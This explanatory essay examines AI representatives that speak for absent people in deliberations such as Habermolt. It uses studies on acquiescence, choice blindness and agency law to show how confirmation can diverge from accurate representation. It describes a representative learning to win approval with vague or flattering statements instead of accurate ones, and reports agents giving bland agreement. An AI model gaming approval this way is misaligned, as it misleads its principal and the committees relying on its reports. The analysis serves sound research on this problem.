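# AI representatives that learn to win confirmation rather than represent accurately

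## How AI representatives state and confirm a person's positions

An AI representative is a software agent that states positions on behalf of a particular person. It runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it can join a discussion or rank proposals while the person is busy. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, calls this person the principal, much as lawyers do for someone whose agent signs a contract. The representative tells other people what the principal thinks about an issue in a sentence or short text called a stance statement.

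Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, traces the idea of AI representatives to a 2018 proposal by César Hidalgo, who wanted software agents to let citizens take part in more decisions, and in finer detail, than elections allow. Gudiño-Rosero and two colleagues later trained language models on Brazilian volunteers' choices among 67 policies from the two main presidential programmes of 2022. The models predicted choices outside their training data better than a rule that assumed every volunteer always sided with the candidate of their own political camp. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, object that a person whom such a model gets wrong has no opportunity to correct it.

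*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an extract from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes a proxy that guesses how the person it represents (the principal) would answer a new policy question, checks the guess with them and adjusts when they correct it. A confirmation is the principal's approval of a stance statement. Ratification is the procedure by which a confirmation turns the statement into the principal's authorised position, and the confirmation rate is the share of submitted statements that the principal confirms. A committee that receives the statement usually cannot question the principal, so it takes the confirmation as evidence that the proxy represented them accurately. The proxy also uses the confirmation to learn what to write next time.

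### Habermolt, from interview to review

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website on which AI agents deliberate for absent users. By May 2026 the site had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar arrangement in which agents interview people and then speak for them.

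A Habermolt agent begins by interviewing its user. The developers instruct it to chat naturally, ask one question at a time and save anything meaningful about what the user thinks or cares about. These notes go into a memory, a free-text document that is carried over to each of the user's debates. The agent chooses what to record, and anything it leaves out will be missing when it later speaks for the user.

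Each user also sets a "heartbeat", the interval at which the agent looks for new debates. At each heartbeat, the agent reviews the open debates and joins those for which it judges its memory of the user sufficient. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences from that memory. The user is absent and may not know that the debate exists. The agent's instructions are to state the position in the first sentence and the strongest reason in the second, without hedging or summarizing both sides. If the memory gives no clear signal on the topic, the agent should write that it has no clear position. Users can instead send the agent to a particular debate, in which case it first conducts a longer interview with them on the topic and updates the memory.

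In this system, the opinion is the stance statement. The agents then propose consensus statements for the whole group and rank them, and a voting rule that compares the statements two at a time picks the winner. Each agent consults the opinion when ranking the proposals, so an error in it can also affect which statement wins.

Users review an opinion after the agent has given it. On a revision page they can edit the opinion, withdraw it, or ask the agent to rewrite it, and the platform then recalculates the group's result. One user had the agent soften its description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Users can also edit the agent's memory, which changes what it writes in later debates but not its earlier opinions. To bring users back, the platform sends a weekly email about one of the agent's recent actions. A language model scores every unreviewed action for the risk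 that it misrepresents the user, and the email leads with the highest-scoring action. The model scores actions against the stored memory, though, so it may miss a misunderstanding that the agent has already written there. Only the user can catch that kind of error, and few users ever revise an opinion.

Low and colleagues list approval, manual edits and rewrites among the ways a user can close a review. But Habermolt counts an opinion as soon as the agent submits it and keeps it in force unless the user intervenes, so most opinions stand because nobody objected. A stricter procedure would hold back each statement, or mark it as provisional, until the user confirmed it.

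### A parent in the debate on social media

One of Habermolt's deliberations was about whether the state should ban social media for people under 15. Low and Duys use it to show how much the interview can shape the answer. A parent who is asked how worried they are about children's mental health online leans towards a ban, but the same parent leans against one when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers may do online.

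Legislators have faced the same choice. On 21 July 2026 the French Parliament passed a law that bans children under 15 from using social networking services. According to Galissaire's *What France's Under-15 Social Media Ban Means for Europe* (2026), the Senate had earlier voted for a narrower version that would have barred under-15s from a blacklist of services and let them use the rest with a parent's consent. Parliament then returned to the blanket ban. Greece plans rules for under-15s from January 2027, according to Anadolu's *Europe moves to curb children's social media access*.

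A parent of a thirteen-year-old might have an AI representative in such a debate. If a neighbour asked, the parent would say that a blanket ban goes too far, that the worst services should be off limits before 15, and that families should decide about the rest. The representative might submit any of four statements.

| Kind of statement | What the representative writes for the parent | What a committee can infer |
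|---|---|---|
| Specific and accurate | "I oppose a blanket ban. Under-15s should stay off a list of the most harmful services, and parents should decide about the others." | The parent would vote against the French law and for the Senate's version. |
| Specific and wrong | "I support a ban on all social media for under-15s, whatever their parents say." | The parent would vote for the French law, which is false. |
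| Vague | "Children deserve to be safe online, and any new rules should strike a sensible balance." | Nothing about the vote. People on both sides could sign it. |
| Flattering | "As a caring parent who has thought about this more deeply than most, I want the best for our children." | Nothing about the vote. The committee gets a kind description of the parent. |

A careful parent will reject the specific and wrong statement. The vague one is harder to fault, because the parent does believe that children deserve safety and that rules should be sensible, and so can confirm it in good faith. The parent can confirm the flattering one in good faith too, and will also enjoy the compliment. The specific and accurate statement most deserves approval, but it also gives the parent the most to quibble with, such as which services count as the most harmful and who draws up the list.

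### Learning from reward

Whether these differences matter depends on whether the representative learns from the parent's response. If it does, the parent's confirmation of one statement also affects what the representative says next.

Researchers who study this kind of learning use "policy" to mean a system's tendency to produce one output rather than another in a given situation. A reward is the signal that training or selection makes the system produce more of. In most training it is a number, and the word doesn't imply that the system feels pleasure or desire. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70 degrees Fahrenheit. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. After each round, the learning procedure makes the actions that brought more reward more probable. Over many rounds the thermostat learns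 to heat the room when it is cold and stop when it is warm, although nobody programmed that rule.

With a language model, the situation is the text that the model receives and the action is the whole response, which usually earns a single reward. For the parent's representative, the situation *x* would consist of the stored memory and the question about the ban, and the action *y* would be a stance statement. Suppose that a confirmation earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The average reward is then

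*J*(π) = Σ π(*y* | *x*) · P(confirm | *x*, *y*),

where the sum runs over all possible statements, π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the representative produces statement *y*, and P(confirm | *x*, *y*) is the probability that the parent approves it. This average is the expected confirmation rate. The parent's real opinion affects it only through what the parent approves, so if the parent would approve the vague statement more often than the accurate one, a policy that always produces the vague statement earns more. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for straying far from the original model, as Lambert explains. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but statements that win more approval still gain ground on the others.

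Developers have traditionally done this training before they release a model. Under continuous learning (the research literature mostly says "continual"), the system keeps changing while people use it. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by when and how the learning happens and where the system keeps the result. It requires that learning during use produce a lasting change, so a model that spends extra computing time on a single answer and is the same afterwards has not learned in this sense.

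A change in a representative's behavior can persist in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, or in stored notes. In the first case, a training procedure would adjust the weights slightly after a confirmation so that similar statements become more probable. In the second, the weights stay the same and only the notes change, as with Habermolt's memory. The agent might add the line "prefers balanced wording" after the parent approves the vague statement. The next time, the same model reads that line and writes something different, so its policy has changed even though its weights have not.

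*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) compares keeping lessons as separate records with training them into a model's weights. People can revise records one by one and keep earlier versions. A lesson spread across a model's weights is much harder to trace to its source or delete, and repeated updates can turn passing feedback, or the system's own mistakes, into lasting behaviour. But a summary may overwrite the record it is based on, and in a large store an old record can rank so low in search results that the agent no longer finds it.

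Anyone can read the agent's notes, which helps the parent, but a note can still mislead. "Prefers balanced wording" looks like a fact about the parent's opinions, when the agent has only observed that the parent once approved a balanced sentence. Someone who checks the memory later would need to know which statement led to the note and what the parent had said before seeing that statement.

### From confirmation to reward

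Suppose the parent's representative learns from confirmations, in its weights or its notes. Over a series of debates it submits statements of all four kinds, and each approval makes it more likely to produce similar ones. The parent almost always approves the vague and flattering statements but sometimes rejects the specific and accurate one over a single word, so the representative gradually submits more of the statements that are easily approved. The confirmation rate rises, and on the developer's dashboard the representative appears to know the parent better and better. Yet a neighbour who wants the full French ban would have confirmed the same vague and flattering statements, so a committee that received them, approved by both people, could not tell the two apart.

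This sequence requires a system that learns from approval, but it can occur even if the representative has no intent to deceive and the parent is careful. Low and colleagues report no training on confirmations at Habermolt, so the platform shows only the setting in which the failure could arise. Its instructions even work against this failure by requiring a clear position in the first sentence, although many of the opinions were very similar.

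People can also approve of an inaccurate agent before any such learning begins. Fell worked with 12 people in Britain to build agents that would represent them on household energy. The participants tested their agents on a few scenarios and corrected the answers that didn't match their views. In a later survey, they answered a new set of scenarios and then rated their agents, and 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. Fell also gave the new scenarios to the agents. Depending on the participant, the agent's choice of sides ranged from full agreement with the principal to almost complete disagreement. Some participants chose neither side of a question, which the agents never did, and the agents more often took a strong position where their principals took a mild one. The participants had not seen this comparison when they rated their agents, and were judging them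 on answers they had already helped correct. Twelve people are too few to show how common this gap is, and Fell warns that opinions on unfamiliar topics shift when people are asked again, so some of the disagreement may come from the participants themselves.

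## What accurate representation is, and whether confirmation can create it

Fell's agents did well in their principals' ratings but less well when compared with their principals' own answers, so "accuracy" needs a definition. A stance statement is accurate to the extent that a reader can tell from it what the principal would say or decide if asked independently, before seeing the representative's version. This is a stricter test than truth. For example, the vague statement about children's safety is true of the parent but has almost no accuracy.

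### Three standards

The definition takes the principal's independent answer as its standard. Researchers who build "digital twins", models based on one person's real responses, use the same standard. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the twin's task as answering new questions as that person would, and adds that no set of inputs ever captures a person fully.

 

Anyone can check a statement against this standard by asking the parent and comparing the answers. But people are not perfectly consistent. If the parent gives the same answer only four times out of five when asked again a month later, a representative that matches the later answer four times out of five has done as well as the parent's own earlier answer. The wording of the question also matters, as the parent's two answers about children's mental health and state power showed, so the test should use the question the committee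 has to decide.

A rival standard is the view the principal would hold after reflection. It has roots in an old dispute about elected politicians. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) contrasts the delegate, who is a mouthpiece for constituents, with the trustee, who uses independent judgement on their behalf. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would betray them. James Madison conceded that enlightened statesmen would not always be in charge.

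The reflection standard falls between these positions because it relies on the parent's judgement, but only after they have reflected. A parent who has never heard of the French Senate's narrower bill might support the full ban offhand but change their mind after reading both bills. However, nobody can observe the result of reflection that has not happened, so a representative could excuse any misreport as the view its principal would eventually reach. The remedy is to let the parent read the bills and then ask for their view without showing them the representative's statement, so that their answer is both considered and independent.

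Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose a third standard: the group should reach an equivalent outcome to the one it would have reached with the person taking part. They describe a group whose members write or vote, and a mechanism τ, such as a voting rule or an AI mediator, that turns their contributions into an outcome ω. Let π stand for how the people themselves would behave and π′ for the same group with one or more of them replaced by representatives. Jarrett and colleagues distinguish three ways in which π′ could be equivalent to π:

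- The representatives are clones: in every situation they produce each possible text with the same probability as the people.
- The texts may differ, but each step of the process leaves every participant with the same expected payoff, however one values what comes next.
- Only the expected payoffs at the end of the whole process have to match.

Under the conditions they set, clones always meet the step-by-step requirement, and anything that meets it also meets the end-of-process requirement. Jarrett and colleagues prefer the last. Cloning demands too much, since a mediator may draw the same conclusion from two differently worded texts. Matching texts one at a time can also miss how small errors grow over several rounds. Their measure is

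*R*(π, π′) = max over τ and *Q* of *L*( E[*Q*(ω) | π, τ], E[*Q*(ω) | π′, τ] ),

where *Q* assigns each participant a value for each outcome, E is the average over possible outcomes and *L* is the distance between the two averages. They call *R* "representativity", although a perfect representative scores zero.

The maximum in the formula matters because a test with a single mechanism might miss a misreport. In a large vote, for example, the parent's statement rarely changes the result, so a representative could submit almost anything without changing it. Taking the worst case over many mechanisms, including one in which the parent's statement decides the result, would expose the misreport.

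The experiment used records of 1,662 sessions in which British groups of three to five people, 2,290 participants in total, discussed political questions. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. Jarrett and colleagues trained language models to write the critique that a particular participant would have written, and tested them on people and questions not in the training data. They then replaced one or all of a group's critiques and had the mediator revise the draft again. Critiques from models without this training significantly lowered the estimated payoffs, while critiques from the trained models left them almost unchanged.

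That is evidence that the standard can be met for one step of a discussion, but the payoffs came from another model that predicts how much people would agree. The mediator also tended to disregard outlying critiques. When the researchers replaced only one person's critique, a language model comparing the resulting consensus statements found little difference between better and worse representatives.

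In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people away. The smaller trained model left out the warning and wrote that it agreed with the draft, which it said captured the nuances well. The larger one also agreed but kept the warning. Nobody had rewarded either model for winning approval, so bland agreement can appear without that incentive.

The outcome standard can also conflict with the independent answer. Anthis and colleagues asked participants to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities before and after each process. Their allocations moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they themselves joined a discussion with AI agents, and by 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them. Some of that movement may be ordinary inconsistency, because the experiment had no comparison group that simply answered twice. Still, a parent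 who attended the debate might have left with a different view from the one in the representative's notes. A representative that faithfully reported those notes would then fail to produce the outcome that the parent's presence would have.

Persuasiveness causes a similar problem. A representative that argues better than its principal could report the principal's view exactly and still produce an outcome the principal would not have achieved. In 5,947 simulated deliberations, Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence on the group's budget when they were told to write longer messages or cooperate less. The outcome standard therefore suits evaluating a whole decision process. For a single stance statement, the independent answer is more useful, because one can check it without modelling the rest of the group.

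### What sets one person apart

A representative can match many of a parent's answers without knowing anything about them. If nearly all parents want platforms to remove child abuse images quickly, a representative that always predicts "yes" will nearly always be right. Psychologists who study how people judge one another's personalities can separate this kind of success from knowledge of the individual. Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, distinguishes normativeness, a person's resemblance to the average person, from distinctiveness.

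In *A More Complete Picture of Personality*, Borkenau and Leising (2016) explain the difference using an imaginary man, Tim, whom they score from 0 to 9 on three traits.

| | Lazy | Self-assured | Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tim's scores | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| The average person's scores | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Tim's difference from the average | +2 | +1 | −1 |

Someone who had never met Tim could write down the average person's scores, and they would correlate with Tim's real scores at about 0.92. But this description would contain nothing specific to Tim, who is lazier, more self-assured and less friendly than most people. Those differences make up his distinctive profile.

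The same subtraction works for opinions. Let *x* be the parent's independent answer to a question, *m* the average answer in the population, and *r* the answer a reader would infer from the representative's statement. Over a series of questions, the representative has normative accuracy if *r* follows *m*, and distinctive accuracy if *r* − *m* follows *x* − *m*. A committee can learn *m* from an opinion poll, but it needs a representative to learn how the parent's answers differ from *m*.

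Digital twins can score fairly high on average accuracy while capturing little of how individuals differ. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins with detailed data about a person reached an average accuracy of 0.748, but random answers scored 0.629, and twins with only demographic information did about as well as the detailed ones. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which reflects whether the twins captured differences between individuals, averaged only 0.197. Fell saw a similar pattern in the energy study. Agents did best on the scenarios where participants agreed with one another, and a description of the individual matters least in those scenarios.

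Habermolt's opinions raise the same concern. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each debate were (higher scores mean more similar texts). Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, against 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions from memory opened with the same four words. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and similar texts may reflect actual agreement among users. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the model were filling gaps in the notes with its default answer.

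Trying to be accurate can help, at least among people. In *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions*, Biesanz and Human showed participants videos of strangers and told half of them to form the most accurate impression possible. Borkenau and Leising report that this group's descriptions were less like a description of the average person and closer to what was distinctive in the strangers' self-descriptions.

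Liking seems to have a different effect. People describe those they like in favourable terms, and favourable descriptions resemble each other, perhaps because there are fewer ways to be ideal than to fall short. Borkenau and Leising suggest that extreme liking may therefore reduce distinctive accuracy. These findings concern personality traits, and we don't know whether they apply to political opinions. But almost any parent could sign the flattering statement about a caring, thoughtful parent, so it too lacks distinctive accuracy.

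### Hard cases

When the principal has no view yet, an accurate statement reports the indecision and any considerations the principal sees on each side. One of Fell's participants felt evenly divided about letting companies limit a household's electricity at certain times in return for discounts. The agent answered that companies should be allowed to do this, as long as customers understood the terms and could opt out. The participant objected that this answer missed their reluctance.

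A representative should also distinguish the principal's indecision from gaps in its own notes. Fell's interviews had not covered electric cars, so the agents had no specific information about them when the survey proposed slower charging when renewable generation was low. Wherever an agent and its principal took opposite sides on this proposal, the agent supported it and the person opposed it. People worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents wrote about the benefits for the grid. It would have been more accurate for the agents to answer that they had no information about this.

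When a person's views contradict each other, their representative should state them conditionally. If it averaged the parent's leanings on mental health and state power into "moderately in favour", it would attribute to the parent a view they never expressed. If the committee needs a yes or no, the representative can give the parent's answer to the committee's own question and add that the parent answered differently when the question was worded another way.

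An agent can also treat one correction as a general principle. A participant in Fell's study opposed a social tariff (a cheaper energy rate for struggling households), and Fell updated the agent's description to match. When a later scenario included such a tariff, the agent opposed it, but the participant was neutral.

If the principal changes their mind, accuracy depends on the date. A statement that correctly reported the parent's view in March was still accurate even if the parent thinks otherwise in June, though it is then a poor guide to the parent's June vote. Low and colleagues note that Habermolt cannot tell whether a user who revises an opinion is correcting the agent or has changed their mind, and they suggest asking the user. Otherwise, a representative that learns from revisions could treat an accurate report as an error.

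The hardest case is a view that the principal adopts only because the representative proposed it. Fell recorded each participant's own answer before showing them the agent's, which makes different kinds of change visible. The agent helped one participant, who opposed automated control of appliances, to state their objection more precisely. After reading its answer, they realised that they disliked control by a third party and would be happy to manage their own use with smart controls.

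Another participant wanted a social tariff to charge different prices at different times of day, partly to discourage people from watching television all day. The agent pointed out that struggling households might find it hard to shift their use. The participant accepted this and praised the agent for capturing everything they would want, although it had just contradicted them. People in some experiments likewise accept altered answers as their own. If Fell had asked only for approval, the agent would have appeared accurate.

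### Views that form in answering

However, the principal may not always have had an earlier view for the representative to report. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people construct many of their preferences when they answer a question. In their best-known experiments, people who chose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win often put a higher price on the second bet, so the order of preference depended on how the researchers asked. Fell draws on their work to argue that a later survey cannot supply a stable truth for scoring an agent. On Fell's account, an agent can come to match its principal because either or both of them change, and the process of building the agent helps produce the match.

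Political theorists have a parallel disagreement. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin treated the represented as people with their own judgement, to whom a representative must respond. Michael Saward puts more weight on the claims representatives make. A politician who speaks for "hard-working families" describes a group and its wishes, and people may come to recognise themselves in that description. Lisa Disch goes further, arguing that representation helps to form constituencies and their preferences, so there may be no prior preferences to compare the representation with.

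Jane Mansbridge describes "anticipatory" representatives, who act on what they expect voters to approve at the next election and may try to change voters' minds before then. For her, a central question is whether they educate voters or manipulate them. An AI representative that learns from confirmations resembles this kind of politician, but it is judged after every statement rather than at each election.

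Suppose the parent had never thought about a list of harmful services until the representative proposed one. The parent considers the list, agrees with it and confirms it. The parent supports the list from then on, so one could say that the statement is accurate because the parent confirmed it. This objection is serious and partly right. People ordinarily form some of their views with someone's help, and a definition of accuracy that treated every such view as false would be useless.

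But the confirmed statement can both describe what the parent thought before reading it and record what they are willing to stand by from now on. Confirmation can authorise the statement as the parent's position, but it is only evidence that the description is accurate, because it cannot change what the parent thought beforehand. A parent might authorise a compromise they dislike because it has a better chance of passing, or refuse to release an accurate account of a view they prefer to keep private.

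The distinction still matters when the parent had no earlier view. If the parent would have confirmed a statement opposing the list just as readily, the representative supplied the content of the new position. A committee that counted a thousand such confirmations as independent opinions would mostly be counting one language model's default answer. Fell's agents were more alike than their principals, and no participant could have noticed this from their own agent alone.

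A view constructed through confirmation can also be tested. If confirming the statement really formed an opinion, the parent should give much the same answer some weeks later, when asked a differently worded question without seeing the statement. If the answer has changed, the parent had only agreed in the moment. If it is much the same, the statement now describes the parent accurately, though the committee should still know that the representative suggested it.

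### Ratification in the law of agency

In American law, ratification is a principal's approval of something another person has already done on their behalf. The act then takes effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start. DeMott, in *Ratification*, describes it as a principal's consent to be bound by an earlier unauthorised act. DeMott was the Reporter for the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law on agents. Ratification backdates the agent's authority, but it doesn't change what the principal wanted at the time. If a lawyer signs an unauthorised settlement on Monday and the client approves it on Friday, the settlement is binding from Monday, even though the client may not have wanted it then.

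Section 4.06 of the Restatement deals with what the principal must know. *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (Ikuta, 2018) applied the rule to unwanted text messages. An agent of Click Media, a marketing company, advertised loans by text in violation of federal law. Flemming Kristensen, who received one of the messages, argued that Click Media had ratified them by accepting the benefits. The appeals court disagreed because Kristensen had not shown that Click Media knew of the violations or of facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate.

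An exception applies to principals who know that they lack information and approve anyway. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a principal who knows that a chandelier came out of an old building approves its purchase without an inspection, and so bears the risk that it needs expensive rewiring. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* (2025) gives a strict version of the general requirement, under which the principal must have consciously decided to approve, with full knowledge of all relevant events.

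The approval must also be specific, and ambiguity counts against it. DeMott describes an injured motorist whose lawyer settled the claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The motorist recovered the same sum from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that this ratified the settlement. The court would not infer ratification from the payment alone, because nothing in the motorist's paperwork stated that accepting the payment would ratify the settlement.

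For the parent, the material facts would include the question before the committee, how it will interpret the statement, and anything important that the representative left out or guessed. If the parent approves "a sensible balance" without knowing that the committee will count it as support for the full ban, they have not knowingly authorised that support. But a parent who is warned that the representative guessed, and confirms without reading further, is closer to the buyer of the chandelier.

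The Restatement also suggests that the agent should raise these facts. An agent who asks a principal to consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal must disclose facts that the agent knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. A similar duty would require an AI representative to point out what a statement omits, so that the parent would not have to discover it.

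The analogy has limits. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, and software is not a person in that sense. Ratification mostly concerns contracts and wrongful acts, while an opinion sent to an advisory committee may have no legal effect. Courts can usually identify the facts material to a sale, but it is less clear which facts are material to an opinion about childhood and the state.

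Some of the legal rules would even be unhelpful. Most legal systems prevent a principal from ratifying only the attractive parts of a contract, because the other party agreed to the whole, but a parent should be able to confirm one sentence and strike out the next. Silence is also hard to interpret. DeMott explains that silence alone does not show consent, though courts may infer consent from past dealings or from a benefit that the principal keeps. Habermolt's users often do not know that their agent has spoken, so their silence is weak evidence of authorisation.

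The knowledge requirement also cannot guarantee accuracy. A parent who knows every material fact may confirm a statement because it is well written, or because it is close enough and they have little time that evening. The statement then has the parent's authority, but the committee still has to find out how well it describes what the parent thinks.

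## What a confirmation tells us about accuracy

The committee has to decide how much the parent's confirmation should count as evidence of accuracy. A positive result on a medical test means little if healthy patients get one nearly as often as sick patients do. Likewise, the weight of a confirmation depends on how often the parent would have confirmed a wrong statement.

### Diagnostic value

To put a number on this, consider only specific statements. Call a statement accurate if it matches the parent's independent answer to the committee's question, and inaccurate if it doesn't. Accuracy is really a matter of degree, but a committee that counts people for and against a ban needs a cut-off somewhere. The diagnostic value of a confirmation is

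*D* = P(confirm | accurate) / P(confirm | inaccurate),

where P(confirm | accurate) is the probability that the parent confirms a statement if it is accurate. Statisticians call this kind of ratio a likelihood ratio.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that a confirmed statement is accurate:

P(accurate | confirm) = P(confirm | accurate) · P(accurate) / P(confirm).

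The same formula with "inaccurate" in place of "accurate" gives the probability that a confirmed statement is inaccurate. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(confirm), which appears in both, and leaves

P(accurate | confirm) / P(inaccurate | confirm) = *D* · P(accurate) / P(inaccurate).

The fraction on the right is the odds, before anyone asked the parent, that the statement was accurate. A confirmation multiplies those odds by *D*.

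Suppose that 70% of the representative's specific statements are accurate, and that the parent confirms 90% of the accurate ones and 30% of the inaccurate ones. The diagnostic value is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Out of 1,000 statements, the parent would respond as follows:

| | Accurate | Inaccurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent confirms | 630 | 90 | 720 |
| Parent rejects | 70 | 210 | 280 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

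Of the 720 confirmed statements, 630 are accurate, so a confirmed statement is accurate with probability 0.875. The other 90 are false confirmations, where the parent approved a statement that misreports their view. Confirmation raises the odds of accuracy from 7:3 to 7:1. A rejection would be even more informative to the committee, because only 70 of the 280 rejected statements are accurate, which lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.25.

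Now suppose that the parent is in a hurry and confirms 95% of all statements, whether accurate or not. The diagnostic value, *D*, falls to 1. Of 950 confirmed statements, 665 (70%) are accurate, the same share the committee would have expected without asking the parent. The confirmation rate has risen from 72% to 95%, but when *D* is 1, a confirmation gives the committee no information about accuracy, however high that rate is.

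A developer also can't work out *D* from the confirmation rate. The rate in the first example was 72%, but a parent who confirmed 72% of the accurate statements and 72% of the inaccurate ones would produce the same rate with a diagnostic value of 1. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs to know which statements were accurate, and the record of confirmations doesn't include that.

A second confirmation of the same statement would multiply the odds by *D* again only if the parent's second judgment were independent of the first. A parent who overlooks a wrong word once will probably overlook it again. Errors also may not cancel out when a committee adds up statements from many principals. In the first example, about 125 of every 1,000 confirmed statements would be wrong. If the representatives had filled gaps in their notes with the same default answer, most of those 125 would be wrong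 in the same direction.

*D* is at most 1 / P(confirm | inaccurate), because no probability exceeds 1. If the parent confirms half of the inaccurate statements, a confirmation can at most double the odds that a statement is accurate, even if they confirm every accurate one. The value of a confirmation therefore depends heavily on how often people confirm inaccurate statements about themselves.

### Agreeing by default

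Survey researchers have long known that people answer "agree", "true" or "yes" more often than "disagree", "false" or "no", regardless of the question. They call this acquiescence. A representative that shows its principal a statement and asks for approval uses the same format as an agree/disagree survey.

Researchers can measure acquiescence by randomly assigning people to read one of two opposite versions of a claim, such as that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump in 2016 or that he did not. If respondents responded only to the content, the share who agreed with the first version would equal the share who disagreed with the second. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment of this kind, in which measured belief in the claims was about 15 percentage points higher with the first type of wording. They then repeated the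 experiment with 2,193 people on the same online survey platform, where the gap was about 12 points, and with 3,036 people from a better-run panel, where it was about 5.

The difference between the panels seems to come largely from inattentive and dishonest answers. On the original platform, people who reported a postgraduate degree showed the most acquiescence, which contradicted decades of research. This pattern disappeared on the better panel, where the researchers could check each person's reported education against the company's records. Cruz and colleagues concluded that some respondents on the original platform were misreporting their education and clicking through the questions. A weaker version of the pattern remained even among people who had passed every attention check.

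A parent who has chosen to use a representative is unlikely to answer dishonestly, as some survey respondents do, and knows their own opinions better than most people know the details of an old election campaign. So the 5-point gap is probably the better guide. But a parent who reviews ten statements before bed may pay no more attention than the people on the cheaper platform. The representative may also ask about matters the parent has never considered, where agreeing is easiest.

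Even mild acquiescence makes a confirmation weaker evidence of accuracy, because it raises the confirmation rate for accurate and inaccurate statements alike. If it affects both versions of a claim equally, a gap of 10 points means about 5 extra points of agreement with each. If a parent would otherwise confirm 85% of accurate statements and 10% of inaccurate ones, adding 5 points to each rate gives 90% and 15%, which lowers the ratio from 8.5 to 6.

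### Choice blindness

People also accept statements that contradict what they said a few minutes earlier. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

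Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when swaps they reported only in a later interview are included. They were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked very different. They explained the swapped choices as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones, and some gave reasons that referred to features only the swapped-in face had.

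Few people care much which of two strangers' faces they prefer, so opinions are a better test. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Half rated general principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news. A hidden paper slip reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read the reversed statements aloud, say whether they agreed, and explain their answers.

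This is close to what a representative does when it asks for confirmation. At the time, participants noticed 33.8% of the reversals of principles and 48.6% of the reversals of current issues, and 69% accepted at least one of their two reversals. 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Those with stronger opinions noticed more often, but participants still missed nearly a third of the reversals of ratings at either end of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice.

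*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar trick, carried out during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. Participants rated 12 policies that divided the two main coalitions, and the experimenter secretly replaced their answers with a set that favoured the other side. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 47% of participants corrected none. The experimenter then added up the altered answers to show which coalition they favoured. For 92% of participants, the total contradicted their original leaning, and all of them accepted it as their own. People who described themselves as politically engaged or certain of their views were no better at catching the changes.

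Some of the Swedish participants also changed how they intended to vote, but *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no such change in Argentina. Participants there were less confident in altered answers than in their real ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration. Letting the parent choose only "confirm" or "reject" would lose this difference in confidence. Asking how sure they are might recover some of it.

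Detection can be much higher. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017), the researchers altered 161 answers on a questionnaire about participants' recollections. Participants corrected 61% of the altered answers, but 72% of participants missed at least one of their three.

### Choices between AI texts

The lowest detection rate comes from work on AI feedback. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 people online to read pairs of AI responses and pick the better one in each, a task developers commonly use to train chatbots. Each participant judged 20 pairs. For four of them, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice.

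Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other answer, which wrongly stated that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised it for giving specific and accurate information.

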